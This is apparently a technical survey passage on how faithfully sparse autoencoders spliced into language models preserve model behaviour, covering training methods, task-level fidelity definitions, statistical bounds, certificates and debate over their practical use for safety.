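An end-to-end SAE can reproduce the model's predictions while changing how the later layers compute them. Suppose a later layer normally holds two signals, each with a strength of 1, and the answer depends only on their sum. A splice that changes the strengths to 2 and 0, or to 0 and 2, gives the same answer. Both solutions have the same end-to-end loss, so training runs with different random seeds can end up with different ones.

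Braun and colleagues found evidence of both problems. Activations at every later layer were much further from the original model's with the plain end-to-end SAE spliced in than with either of the other SAEs. Its features also differed a lot between seeds, while ordinary and downstream-matched SAEs learned similar features each time.

This is a serious drawback for anyone studying circuits. In the example, a researcher using the first SAE would conclude that only the first signal matters, and one using the second SAE would conclude that only the second does, although the original model uses both. In IOI, the model with an SAE spliced in might still predict "Mary" by relying on the backup name-mover heads while the main ones do very little. The logit difference could stay about the same even though the circuit had changed.

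The downstream term discourages this. In the example, both altered solutions have a squared error of 2 at the later layer, so the term now penalises both. In GPT-2 Small, the downstream-matched SAE's errors at the last layers were almost the same as the ordinary SAE's. However, squared error again counts differences that may not affect the output, and Braun and colleagues acknowledge that this could encourage the SAE to learn less important features. The term is also averaged over text, so it does little to preserve the model's usual computation on a rare task.

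### A short final stage of KL training

End-to-end training is slow partly because every step has to run the language model all the way to its output. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trained SAEs in the ordinary way for most of the run and added KL only for the last 25 million tokens. The loss in this final stage is

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\lVert a - \hat a \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\, \text{KL}\Big), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\lVert a - \hat a \rVert_2^2}{\text{KL}}$$

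The scaling factor $\alpha$ is recalculated for each batch and treated as a constant during the update, so the KL and squared-error terms have the same size. Keeping the squared error matters because training on KL alone gave almost the same loss when the autoencoder was spliced into the model but a much worse reconstruction, which leaves more room for the changes in computational pathway described above.

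The short final stage reduced the increase in loss from splicing in the autoencoder by 20 to 50 percent. In Gemma-2-2B, it matched or beat full end-to-end training at 40, 80 and 160 active features and took about half as long, but it did worse at 20. At 160, even ordinary training without KL did about as well as full end-to-end training, so the large advantage of end-to-end training in GPT-2 Small doesn't carry over to every setting.

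Results on SAEBench were mixed. Fine-tuning ReLU SAEs improved their scores for sparse probing and RAVEL but lowered their scores for removing spurious correlations. TopK SAEs changed less, and their RAVEL scores fell. SAEs trained end to end from the start scored lower on RAVEL and several other measures, even though splicing them in raised the model's loss by a similar amount. Karvonen suggests two explanations, which the experiments don't decide between. The features of these SAEs may reflect the model's computation more faithfully but be more entangled, or training on consecutive tokens instead of shuffled ones may have harmed the SAEs.

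Karvonen expects the lower KL divergence to help circuit analysis by reducing the influence of error nodes. That is plausible, but he ran no circuit-level evaluation.

### Changing the model to suit the SAE

Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the SAE alone and trained the language model around it. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds the product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix:

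$$W' = W + AB$$

Training keeps the original weights $W$ frozen and changes only $A$ and $B$, to minimise the KL divergence between the original model and the adapted model with the SAE spliced in. This takes far less computation than end-to-end training. On Google's Gemma Scope SAEs, 15 million tokens of adaptation reduced the increase in loss from splicing by 30 to 55 percent.

The method also helped when several SAEs were inserted at once, which lets their errors build up. With seven SAEs in Llama-3.1-8B, the model's total loss was 7.83 nats before adaptation and 2.78 after. With three, the loss fell from 3.55 to 2.45, which is lower than the loss with a single SAE and no adaptation.

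An ordinary splice tests whether the original later layers can work from the SAE's reconstruction. After adaptation, a good result shows only that slightly different layers can learn to do so. For example, an attention head that relies on a strong signal to find "Mary" might learn to respond to the weaker one in the reconstruction. The adapted model would then give the right answer, but this wouldn't show that the SAE had preserved what the original head relies on.

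With JumpReLU SAEs, which turn a feature on when it passes a learned threshold, Chen and colleagues put adapters only in the layers after the SAE, because earlier adapters could change how many features are active. TopK SAEs fix that number, so the researchers could adapt every layer. But adapters before the SAE change the activations it receives, so its features describe the adapted model at that point too.

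Chen and colleagues accept that adapting the model is unsuitable for some purposes, but argue that it gives a closer match to the original model for anyone who is splicing in an SAE anyway. They also checked whether adaptation changed how the model computes its outputs. Over 500,000 tokens, activations after the splice were slightly closer to the original ones with adaptation than without it. The average result is reassuring, but they haven't shown that the method leads to more faithful circuits.

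Splicing the SAE into Gemma-2-2B reduced accuracy on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, from 49.3 percent to 44.2. Adaptation raised it to 45.8, recovering about a third of the loss. In the 27-billion-parameter version, the SAE reduced accuracy from 72.1 percent to 70.9, and adaptation raised it to 71.3, a gain within the margin of error.

Average loss fell, but loss rose on 37 percent of tokens. Chen and colleagues don't say what those tokens had in common, so we can't tell whether the increases were concentrated in particular tasks.

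Adapting the model and fine-tuning the SAE seem to correct much of the same error. Karvonen found that each method reduced the loss by itself, but combining them added little. Restricting the fine-tuning to a rank-two change in the SAE's weights still gave more than half of the benefit. A rank-two change can shift the decoder's feature directions only within a plane, so it can't supply thousands of missing directions for rare names. Much of the average improvement therefore probably comes from correcting a simple error that many tokens share.

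### Preserving linear readouts

Decoder-preserving SAEs are trained to keep information available in the reconstruction, without using the model's output. Two reconstructions with the same squared error can preserve different information, so *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* adds a loss term that penalises damage to linear readouts, which predict a quantity from a weighted sum of the activations.

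Write $X$ for a table of activations with one row for each of $n$ tokens. Fitting a readout by ridge regression, which penalises large weights, turns any list of target values $y$ into the predictions $K_X y$, where

$$K_X = X(X^\top X + n\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top$$

Here $\lambda$ is the strength of the ridge penalty. The method fits one set of readouts to the original activations and another to the reconstructions $\hat X$, and adds their disagreement to the loss:

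$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha \frac{\lVert X - \hat X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X \rVert_F^2} + \gamma\, \frac{\lVert (K_X - K_{\hat X})\,Y \rVert_F^2}{\lVert K_X Y \rVert_F^2} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}}$$

$Y$ holds random targets, $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ weight the two terms, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}}$ is the sparsity penalty, if the SAE uses one.

The readout term gives weak signals more relative weight than squared error does. In a simplified case with no sparsity, leaving out a direction with total squared strength $\sigma^2$ adds $\sigma^2$ to the squared error and $\big(\sigma^2/(\sigma^2 + n\lambda)\big)^2$ to the readout term. If $n\lambda = 1$, leaving out a direction with $\sigma^2 = 100$ adds 100 times as much to the squared error as leaving out one with $\sigma^2 = 1$, but only about four times as much to the readout term.

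The loss still needs the squared error because the readouts are refitted to the reconstruction. If the SAE swapped two coordinates on every token, refitted readouts would work just as well, but the model's own later layers would read each signal from the wrong coordinate.

In the three pairs of GPT-2 Small SAEs described earlier, each with about 32 active features, the new loss reduced the distortion of readouts on held-out text by 10.6 to 11.4 percent at nearly equal squared error. A higher weight on the readout term reduced distortion by about 24 percent but raised squared error by about 7 percent.

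The study then spliced each SAE into the unchanged model. Before looking at the results, it set a noninferiority test that the new SAEs would pass if their average KL, allowing for sampling error, was at most 1 percent higher than the ordinary SAEs'. All three passed, with KL 1 to 2.6 percent lower.

On 2,048 IOI prompts, however, accuracy was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower than with the matching ordinary SAE in all three pairs, and the logit difference was further from the original model's. The study doesn't identify the cause. The information may still have been there in a form that a new readout could use but the frozen attention heads could not.

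The method didn't make individual features cleaner either. The study compared one pair of SAEs for Pythia-160M by training classifiers to recognise concepts from only five features each. Across 60 families of concepts, the average AUC was 0.004 lower with the new loss. With only one pair, this is best read as a lack of improvement rather than evidence of harm.

All of these SAEs used random targets, which give no task special protection. The loss can also favour targets that the researcher specifies. In artificial data with a known group of weak signals, favouring specified targets reduced distortion on new combinations of those signals by 25 percent without worsening reconstruction. Nobody has yet reported the same experiment for a language task such as IOI, where the researcher would first have to know which signals to protect.

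### Training text from one subject

Task SAEs on IOI show how much the choice of training text can help when the task is known in advance. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) choose training text for a whole subject rather than a single task. They start with a general SAE and a small sample of relevant text, search a large corpus for similar passages, and continue training the SAE on those passages with the usual loss, squared error plus an L1 penalty.

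For physics, the researchers used a 9,200-token sample to find 13.9 million tokens of related web text. At the same sparsity, the resulting SAE did less damage to Gemma-2B's predictions on physics papers than one given further training on general web text. It also had features for more of the rare words in those papers. Searching for passages by meaning worked better than searching by words, especially on physics questions written in a different format from the papers.

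Training an SAE on more text about a subject makes that subject's rare features more common in the data, so learning them reduces the loss more. But the loss still doesn't measure how the SAE's errors affect the model's output, and learning features needed for other subjects now reduces the loss less. Substituting a physics SAE might therefore preserve a model's knowledge of particles better than a general SAE would, but make the model worse at telling Mary from John. Muhamed and colleagues don't test this.

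They also try a loss that gives more weight to the worst-reconstructed examples. For $N$ examples with ordinary losses $L_1, \dots, L_N$, the tilted loss is

$$\tilde L_t = \frac{1}{t} \log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{t L_i}\right)$$

As $t$ approaches zero, the tilted loss approaches the average loss, and as $t$ grows, it approaches the largest single loss. Take four examples with losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5. The average is 2, but with $t = 1$ the tilted loss is 3.7, and the example with a loss of 5 receives 95 percent of the weight in the next update, compared with 25 percent under the average.

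In a one-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, an SAE with a very large $t$ had a lower maximum error but a slightly higher average error. Its errors on rare words were also smaller and more consistent. This comes closer to protecting the worst case, but the worst case here is the token with the largest loss, so a small error in an important direction can still ruin an answer without receiving extra weight.

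Muhamed and colleagues tested specialised SAEs, trained with the untilted loss, on a circuit-editing problem. A classifier built on Pythia-70M had to tell professors from nurses, but the professors in its training data were all men and the nurses all women, so it learned to rely on gender. The researchers removed the features that contributed most to this reliance, then tested the classifier on equal numbers of men and women in each profession.

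| SAEs used for the edit | Accuracy | Accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| None (original classifier) | 61.9% | 24.4% |
| General | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| Specialised | 90.2% | 88.5% |
| General, classifier then retrained | 93.1% | 89.0% |
| Specialised, classifier then retrained | 93.4% | 89.5% |

The specialised SAEs helped the worst group a great deal, but the advantage almost disappeared after retraining. Their features accounted for some of the influence that had previously passed through error nodes, which suggests they had captured more of what the classifier used. However, removing unwanted information improves the score on this test, so a good score doesn't show that the classifier would keep working on the reconstructions alone.

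### Text generated by the model

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, worry that outside text may contain material the model never learned to handle, and that SAEs trained on it may learn features of the text rather than of the model. They therefore have each model generate its own training text, usually about 100 million tokens, starting from only the beginning-of-sequence token. The SAE is a standard TopK SAE trained with the usual squared-error loss.

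Training SAEs on text generated by the model itself had the clearest benefit over training on text that didn't suit the model. Cho and colleagues trained pairs of SAEs with different seeds and counted how many features had a close match in the other SAE. In Pythia-2.8B, which has no instruction training, 29 percent of features matched when the SAEs were trained on the model's own text, compared with 13 to 22 percent when they were trained on sets of instructions and answers.

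Training on web text usually made features as consistent across seeds as training on the model's own text, or more so. In Llama-3.1-8B, only 9 percent of features matched across seeds with the model's own text, compared with 9 to 11 percent with web text. So training on the model's own text doesn't stop features from changing from seed to seed.

Classifiers for properties such as sentiment and grammatical acceptability did best with SAEs trained on the self-generated text in 12 of 18 comparisons. In five of seven models, these SAEs also had fewer "fake features", which are features that often respond to random sequences of tokens. Splicing in these SAEs degraded the model less than splicing in SAEs trained on one web collection, FineWeb, but about as much as those trained on another, the Pile.

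Training on self-generated text preserves what the model tends to write without a prompt. A task that rarely appears in that text will have little influence on training, even if the model does it well when asked. For example, GPT-2 Small can complete a sentence about Mary and John almost perfectly, but it may seldom write one unprompted. The samples also lacked variety in some respects, with the first tokens that Gemma-2B generated covering only 0.4 percent of its vocabulary. Cho and colleagues suggest using a higher sampling temperature or more varied starting tokens to broaden the samples.

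## What uniform fidelity would require

A sparse autoencoder has uniform fidelity on a class of tasks if splicing it in changes the model's output by no more than a set tolerance on every task in the class. Low average damage on text falls far short of guaranteeing this for rare tasks. Researchers can establish it for a list of tasks by testing each one, which takes moderate effort, but the result doesn't extend to other tasks.

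### A definition

Treat a task $t$ as a probability distribution $D_t$ over prompts. For a prompt $x$, write $p_x$ for the original model's distribution over the next token and $q_x$ for the spliced model's. An SAE has uniform fidelity on a class of tasks $\mathcal{T}$, with tolerance $\varepsilon$, if

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_t}\big[\text{KL}(p_x, q_x)\big] \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every task } t \in \mathcal{T}$$

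where KL is the divergence from earlier sections, with the original model first. One could also define the tolerance in terms of accuracy or logit difference.

How demanding uniform fidelity is depends on the class of tasks. If the only task is predicting ordinary web text, the definition reduces to average KL. If every prompt counts as a separate task, the SAE has to be accurate on every prompt. Useful classes lie in between, such as "all the tasks in this benchmark" or "every task that makes up at least one in 10,000 tokens of web text".

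Uniform fidelity over tasks still allows failures on individual prompts, because each task's KL is an average. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) compared the full GPT-2 Small with its IOI circuit, replacing everything outside the circuit with activations from other prompts. Over a million pairs of prompts, KL averaged 5.15 but reached 14.64. Many of the worst cases involved romantic objects, such as a kiss or a necklace. The circuit for choosing a later year was more reliable, with a maximum KL of 5.31, and its top answer matched the full model's even in its ten worst cases. These results are for circuits, not SAEs, but an SAE's KL could also vary widely across the prompts in a task.

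Sampling can put an upper bound on how often bad prompts occur. With 1,282 independent prompts, the 96th percentile of KL in the sample has a 95 percent chance of being at least as high as the true 95th percentile. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that a similar bound on the 99.9th percentile, with 99.9 percent confidence, requires 31,236 prompts. But sampling can't bound the KL of the worst prompt, because that prompt may not be in the sample.

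### Fidelity when the researcher intervenes

Researchers often use SAEs to predict what will happen when they change something inside the model. For that purpose, the spliced model must respond to the change as the original would. If $p_x^{(i)}$ and $q_x^{(i)}$ are the two models' outputs under intervention $i$, the requirement becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_t}\big[\text{KL}(p_x^{(i)}, q_x^{(i)})\big] \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } t \in \mathcal{T} \text{ and } i \in \mathcal{I}$$

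where the set of interventions $\mathcal{I}$ includes doing nothing.

A spliced model can match the original on ordinary runs but behave differently when components are knocked out. In GPT-2 Small, knocking out all three name-mover heads hardly affects performance on IOI because backup heads take over. Suppose an SAE preserves the information the name-movers need but loses what the backup heads need. The spliced model would still answer "Mary" on ordinary runs, but knocking out the name-movers would ruin its answer and leave the original model's intact. A researcher who ran the experiment only on the spliced model would wrongly conclude that GPT-2 Small can't do IOI without the name-movers.

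*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses neural network verification software to find circuits that provably match the full model throughout a continuous region of inputs, or under a continuous range of patched values. Its experiments use vision models, and its guarantees concern circuits. A comparable proof for a language model with an SAE spliced in would have to cover all the layers after the SAE.

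### What a low average implies for one task

Average KL does limit the damage to a task if the task's prompts also occur in ordinary text. Let $D$ be the distribution of ordinary text, and suppose that every prompt is at most $C$ times as likely under the task as under $D$. Since KL is never negative,

$$\mathbb{E}_{D_t}[\text{KL}] = \sum_x D_t(x)\,\text{KL}(p_x, q_x) \;\le\; C \sum_x D(x)\,\text{KL}(p_x, q_x) = C\;\mathbb{E}_{D}[\text{KL}]$$

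Task KL is therefore at most $C$ times average KL. With an average KL of 0.08 nats and $C = 100{,}000$, the limit is 8,000 nats. This limit is too loose to be useful, because a model that gave all of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens the same probability would have a KL of at most 10.8 nats. To guarantee a task KL of at most 0.1 nats, the average KL would have to be at most one millionth of a nat. The ordinary SAEs of Ognev and colleagues had an average KL of 0.19 to 0.40.

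Even $C = 100{,}000$ is optimistic for a benchmark made from templates. GPT-2 Small's loss on web text is about 3.3 nats per token, so a typical 14-token sentence, the length of the Mary and John prompt, has a probability of roughly one in $10^{20}$. Makelov and colleagues' templates and words allow about 1.5 billion combinations. If these were all equally likely, each prompt would be tens of billions of times as likely under the benchmark as in web text. A much smaller $C$ is reasonable only if the splice does about as much damage to the benchmark's prompts as to similar sentences on the web, which is an assumption about the SAE that would need testing.

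If a prompt never occurs in the text, $C$ is infinite and the average puts no upper bound on the damage for that prompt. For example, an average over sequences of at most 128 tokens can't bound the damage at position 500.

A better bound uses the whole distribution of KL instead of its average. The conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average KL over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of tokens in a large text sample. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018) describes it as the expected loss of the worst subpopulation of size $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 1/C$, it is also the highest possible average KL for any task whose prompts are at most $C$ times as likely in the task as in text. If the worst 0.001 percent of tokens had an average KL of 6 nats, no task with $C = 100{,}000$ could have an average KL above 6. This bound is far tighter than 8,000,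 but still too loose to guarantee that task behaviour is preserved.

Estimating this tail takes a lot of text, since even ten million tokens contain only 100 in the worst 0.001 percent.

Researchers could also try to reduce the tail in training. *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, 2020) gives a procedure that controls the worst-case loss over all subpopulations of a given size, without needing to identify them. Duchi and colleagues tested it on problems such as predicting wine quality and repeat offending. The tilted loss that Muhamed and colleagues used for SAEs has a similar aim. However, a training batch of a few thousand tokens would usually contain no examples of a subpopulation as small as one token in 100,000.

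### When a small KL preserves the answer

A tolerance in nats is hard to interpret without knowing what it means for the model's answers. Pinsker's inequality provides a link. It states that

$$\delta(p, q) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(p, q)}$$

where $\delta$, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any set of tokens.

Suppose the original model's top token leads the next one by $g$. For the spliced model to prefer a different token, the top token's probability must fall, the other's must rise, or both, by at least $g$ in total. Neither can change by more than $\delta$, so this requires $\delta \ge g/2$. Combining this with Pinsker's inequality, the top answer is safe whenever

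$$\text{KL}(p, q) < \frac{g^2}{2}$$

In the earlier example, "Mary" has 49 percent and "John" 1.4 percent. The lead is 0.476, so the inequality guarantees that "Mary" stays ahead if KL is below 0.113 nats. This threshold is conservative, since the smallest KL that can bring the two names level on this prompt is about 0.29 nats, when both have 25.2 percent and nothing else changes.

These thresholds apply to a single prompt, but uniform fidelity is defined by the average KL over a task. If KL averages $\varepsilon$ over the task, at most a fraction $\varepsilon/k$ of prompts can have a KL of $k$ or more. If every prompt had the same probabilities as this one, a task KL of 0.1 would guarantee only that "John" catches up on at most 35 percent of prompts, even using the exact threshold of 0.29. Lowering this bound below 5 percent would require a task KL of about 0.014.

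These are worst cases, and a real splice with a task KL of 0.1 might change very few answers. But a guarantee has to cover the worst case, so testing accuracy directly is easier on tasks where the right answer matters.

### The cost of testing a list of tasks

For a finite list of tasks, a researcher can write prompts for each one and count how often the splice turns a right answer into a wrong one. Hoeffding's inequality limits how misleading the count can be. If the true rate on a task is $r$ and the rate on $n$ independent prompts is $\hat r$, then

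$$\Pr\big(r > \hat r + m\big) \le e^{-2nm^2}$$

where $m$ is the margin of error. With $K$ tasks, there are $K$ chances of being misled. The union bound says that the probability of at least one such error is no more than the sum of the separate probabilities, $K e^{-2nm^2}$. Setting this to 5 percent gives

$$n = \frac{\ln(K/0.05)}{2m^2}$$

Testing 1,000 tasks with a margin of 5 percentage points takes about 1,980 prompts per task. If the observed rate is 2 percent or less on every task, the researcher can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is at most 7 percent on all 1,000.

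| Tasks | Margin | Prompts per task | Prompts in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 points | 600 | 600 |
| 1,000 | 5 points | 1,980 | 2 million |
| 1,000,000 | 5 points | 3,360 | 3.4 billion |
| 1,000 | 1 point | 49,500 | 50 million |

Adding tasks hardly changes the number of prompts each task needs, because that number grows only logarithmically with the number of tasks, $K$. Greater precision requires many more prompts, with a margin one fifth as large taking 25 times as many.

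Two million short prompts come to perhaps 40 million tokens, only a few times as many as Zeng and colleagues used to measure average damage. Supplying the computing power is therefore easier than finding 1,000 tasks that the original model can do, each with clear answers and enough variety. The guarantee covers only prompts that the researcher's procedure could have produced. If every IOI prompt comes from three templates, prompts from a fourth count as a new task, which the guarantee does not cover.

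Tasks that aren't on the list remain untested, however many prompts the researcher uses. Choosing the tasks at random from a larger collection would help somewhat. If 1,000 randomly chosen tasks all met the tolerance, the researcher could be 95 percent confident that no more than about 0.3 percent of the collection fails, setting aside sampling error within each task. That would be valuable evidence, but in a collection of a million tasks it would still allow up to about 3,000 failures. The researcher also couldn't sample from everything a language model can do, because nobody has a complete collection of those tasks.

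### An infinite class that can be checked

For some classes of tasks, mathematics can replace the list. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* gives an example with linear readouts. In the notation used earlier, fitting a readout to the original activations turns target values $y$ into the predictions $K_X y$, and fitting it to the reconstructions gives $K_{\hat X}\, y$. The largest squared difference over all targets of length 1 is

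$$\max_{\lVert y \rVert = 1} \lVert (K_X - K_{\hat X})\,y \rVert^2 = \lVert K_X - K_{\hat X} \rVert_{\text{op}}^2$$

The right side is the square of the matrix's largest singular value, which a computer can calculate directly. If this square is below the tolerance, the reconstruction preserves all of the infinitely many readouts to within that tolerance.

The same approach can show whether one SAE is at least as good as another on every readout. Let $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ be the matrices $K_X - K_{\hat X}$ for the two SAEs. The second SAE is never worse exactly when $\Delta_1^\top \Delta_1 - \Delta_2^\top \Delta_2$ has no negative eigenvalues. None of the decoder-preserving SAEs for GPT-2 Small passed this test against its ordinary counterpart. The ordinary SAE was clearly better on between 8.7 and 10.0 percent of random readouts.

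This guarantee applies to the tokens used in the calculation and to linear readouts refitted to the reconstruction. GPT-2 Small's later layers are nonlinear and are not refitted. An equivalent guarantee for the frozen model would need a limit on how much those layers can amplify each possible error.

### A certificate for spliced models

In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) provide a formal guarantee that does use the frozen model. It is an upper bound on the original model's average loss, calculated using the model with an SAE spliced in. They argue that if this bound is informative, the SAE must have kept enough of the model's predictive behaviour.

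They first make the loss bounded by mixing the model's prediction half and half with a uniform guess over the vocabulary. Without this step, a single token to which the model gave almost no probability could have an enormous loss, and Hoeffding's inequality wouldn't apply. They then run 2.24 million tokens of web text through the SAE and record every feature that becomes active. This set is the feature pool, $G$. On $N$ new sequences of 32 tokens, they measure the terms of the certificate:

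$$R \;\le\; \hat R_G + \hat\epsilon + \Delta\hat\eta + \text{sampling terms}$$

Here $R$ is the original model's true average loss. $\hat R_G$ is the measured loss with the SAE spliced in, using only features from the pool. $\hat\epsilon$ is the average absolute difference in loss between the original and spliced models, and $\hat\eta$ is the share of inputs that need a feature outside the pool. $\Delta$ is the width of the range of possible losses, about 17 bits for Meta's Llama-3-8B. (One bit is 0.69 nats.)

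For an SAE at layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, 10,000 sequences give the following values, which don't add up exactly because of rounding:

| Term | Bits per token |
|---|---|
| Loss with the SAE spliced in | 6.21 |
| Difference from the original model | 0.92 |
| Features missing from the pool | 0.05 |
| Allowance for sampling error | 0.75 |
| Certificate | 7.92 |

With 95 percent confidence, the original model's average loss is therefore at most 7.92 bits. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal call a certificate non-vacuous if it is below the loss of a uniform guess, which is 16.97 bits for this model.

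That is a low bar for an SAE. The original model's measured loss is 5.29 bits, and the damage from the splice counts twice, once in the spliced model's loss and again in the difference. With unlimited data and no missing features, a splice could therefore raise the loss by as much as $(16.97 - 5.29)/2 \approx 5.8$ bits per token and still pass. An increase that large would reduce the typical probability of the correct token, after mixing with the uniform guess, by a factor of more than 50.

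The second term is more relevant to fidelity than the certificate as a whole. The same method gives 95 percent confidence that the true average difference at layer 30 is at most about 1.15 bits. This is a guarantee about the splice, but only for web text from the same source.

### Results by model and layer

Certificates are hard to compare across models because they include the original model's loss. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal kept 64 active features in each SAE and also tested the spliced models on three sets of questions. In WinoGrande, the model chooses which of two candidates fits a sentence. PIQA covers everyday physical problems, and in HellaSwag the model chooses the most sensible continuation of a passage.

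| | GPT-2 Small, layer 6 | Gemma-2B, layer 12 | Llama-3-8B, layer 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original loss (bits) | 7.19 | 5.94 | 5.30 |
| Spliced loss (bits) | 7.39 | 6.41 | 6.21 |
| Certificate (bits) | 8.28 | 7.72 | 7.92 |
| Accuracy lost on WinoGrande (points) | −0.7 | 6.4 | 8.6 |
| Accuracy lost on PIQA (points) | 1.0 | 6.6 | 4.2 |
| Accuracy lost on HellaSwag (points) | 1.0 | 9.2 | 5.2 |

GPT-2 Small's certificate is the highest and so apparently the worst, but its splice did the least damage by every other measure. Its WinoGrande result means little because the original model's accuracy was only 51 percent, and guessing would give 50 percent.

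Within Llama-3-8B, the certificate follows the damage more closely. The second column below shows the value that the certificate would approach with unlimited data.

| Layer | Certificate limit (bits) | Same top token | WinoGrande | PIQA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No SAE | – | – | 70.5% | 80.4% | 63.4% |
| 4 | 26.3 | 1% | 50.3% | 48.7% | 27.3% |
| 8 | 25.2 | 0% | 50.9% | 48.6% | 25.2% |
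| 12 | 19.3 | 15% | 52.6% | 50.2% | 30.6% |
| 16 | 17.0 | 18% | 56.1% | 59.7% | 40.3% |
| 20 | 12.5 | 36% | 56.0% | 63.5% | 44.1% |
| 24 | 10.7 | 47% | 64.6% | 73.6% | 54.1% |
| 28 | 10.5 | 50% | 59.2% | 76.2% | 56.2% |
| 30 | 7.2 | 67% | 61.9% | 76.2% | 58.2% |

The splices at layers 4 and 8 reduce the model's performance almost to chance. The certificate is vacuous there and also at layers 12 and 16, where no amount of further data would change that. The certificate passes from layer 20 onward, but at layer 20 the spliced model's top token matches the original's only 36 percent of the time. Even at layer 30, the top tokens differ a third of the time.

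The certificate doesn't rank the late layers correctly for every task. It ranks layer 30 above layer 24, which matches the accuracies on PIQA and HellaSwag, but accuracy on WinoGrande is higher at layer 24. The accuracies have no error margins, so part of this mismatch may be noise. Still, one average over web text can't identify the best layer for each task if the best layer differs between tasks.

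Errors at early layers of Llama started larger and grew more as they passed through later layers. In GPT-2 Small, the certificates were nearly the same at every layer, so the Llama pattern isn't a general rule. The Llama figures may also understate the fidelity of its SAEs, which their developers trained with 192 active features, not 64.

### Uniform over feature pools

A second version of the certificate has a "uniform" term, but it doesn't refer to tasks. In the basic version, the researchers choose one feature pool before testing, and the guarantee applies to that pool. The stricter version bounds the spliced loss simultaneously for every possible pool of the same size. If the SAE has $m$ features and the pool has $P$, there are $\binom{m}{P}$ such pools, so the union bound adds $\ln\binom{m}{P}$ inside one of the sampling terms:

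$$\Delta\sqrt{\frac{\ln\binom{m}{P} + \ln(60)}{2N}}$$

In GPT-2 Small, the pool contains 24,510 of 24,576 features, and the logarithm is about 454. With 10,000 sequences, this raises the certificate from 8.28 to 10.42 bits. In Llama-3-8B, the certificate rises from 7.92 to 13.74 bits.

The stricter certificate would hold whichever pool of that size the researchers had let the SAE draw its features from. It would not cover every task, because tasks differ in the prompts the model receives and the certificate still averages the loss over the same web text. If IOI makes up one token in 10,000 of that text, it has as little influence on the stricter certificate as on the basic one. To cover 1,000 tasks, the researchers would need separate prompts for each and a union bound over the tasks, as in the testing calculation above.

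Another of their experiments illustrates how little average loss depends on rare features. They removed from the Llama pool every feature that had appeared fewer than 50 times in the 2.24 million tokens, which was nearly 14 percent of the dictionary. Although 89 percent of new inputs would have used at least one of the removed features, the spliced loss rose by only 0.0001 bits. Some of these features may be useless for every task, but if one were essential to a rare task, this average would be unlikely to reveal it. The certificate got much worse, because its third term assumes the greatest possible damage whenever a feature is missing.

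The certificate also applies only to the kind of text used to calculate it. It remained informative when 15 percent of tokens were replaced with random ones, but became vacuous on completely random tokens. The second result isn't strong evidence against the SAEs, since no language model can predict random tokens well.

### How much fidelity is enough

Researchers disagree about whether anyone needs guarantees this strong. Some consider partly faithful SAEs already useful as a source of ideas to check by other means. Others want more assurance before relying on SAEs, especially for safety.

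The second group can point to disappointing results on practical tasks. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs help to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, including jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. They trained classifiers on the model's activations and on SAE features, then tested both kinds on new datasets and new jailbreaks. A linear classifier on the activations achieved an almost perfect AUC of 0.999 on the new material. Classifiers using a single SAE feature did much worse. Those using about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of prompts but clearly worse on new ones. Further training the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap.

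They also trained linear classifiers on the SAE's reconstructions, which comes closer to testing fidelity. Compared with classifiers using the original activations, AUC was only 0.002 lower on prompts similar to the training data, but 0.048 lower on prompts unlike it. The reconstructions had therefore lost some information about harmful intent. Because the classifiers were fitted to the reconstructions, these results don't show whether the spliced model would treat harmful requests differently.

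Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested SAE-based classifiers on 113 datasets. For each dataset, they used validation data to choose the best classifier, first from ordinary methods alone and then with SAE-based ones included. Adding the SAE-based classifiers brought no consistent improvement, even when training examples were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled. A companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, warns that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to performance on the tasks people care about.

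After these and other results, Google DeepMind's team gave fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority. They had hoped that SAEs might reveal the model's true concepts completely and crisply, but no longer expected this of current methods. Smith and colleagues say that a decent approximation may still be good enough for debugging strange behaviour or detecting deception. For example, they had used their own SAEs to find that only the harmless examples in their data contained questions, so a classifier could have learned to look for question marks.

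Sam Marks, the first author of *Sparse Feature Circuits*, disputes what the classification tests show, arguing that even a perfect SAE might not produce classifiers that generalise better than ordinary ones. He also doubts that exhaustive, highly accurate interpretability is worth much more than the approximate kind, and thinks that if interpretability will ever be useful, rough versions should be useful now. He accepts that people who hoped for "enumerative safety", a plan that depends on an exhaustive and accurate account of the model's computation, have good reason to be disappointed.

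Marks's main example of a practical use is removing an unwanted influence from a classifier without labelled data that isolates that influence, as in the experiment with professors and nurses. This doesn't require a complete reconstruction. However, he acknowledges that simply deleting gendered words from the text also works well on that task, which makes the experiment's success less impressive.

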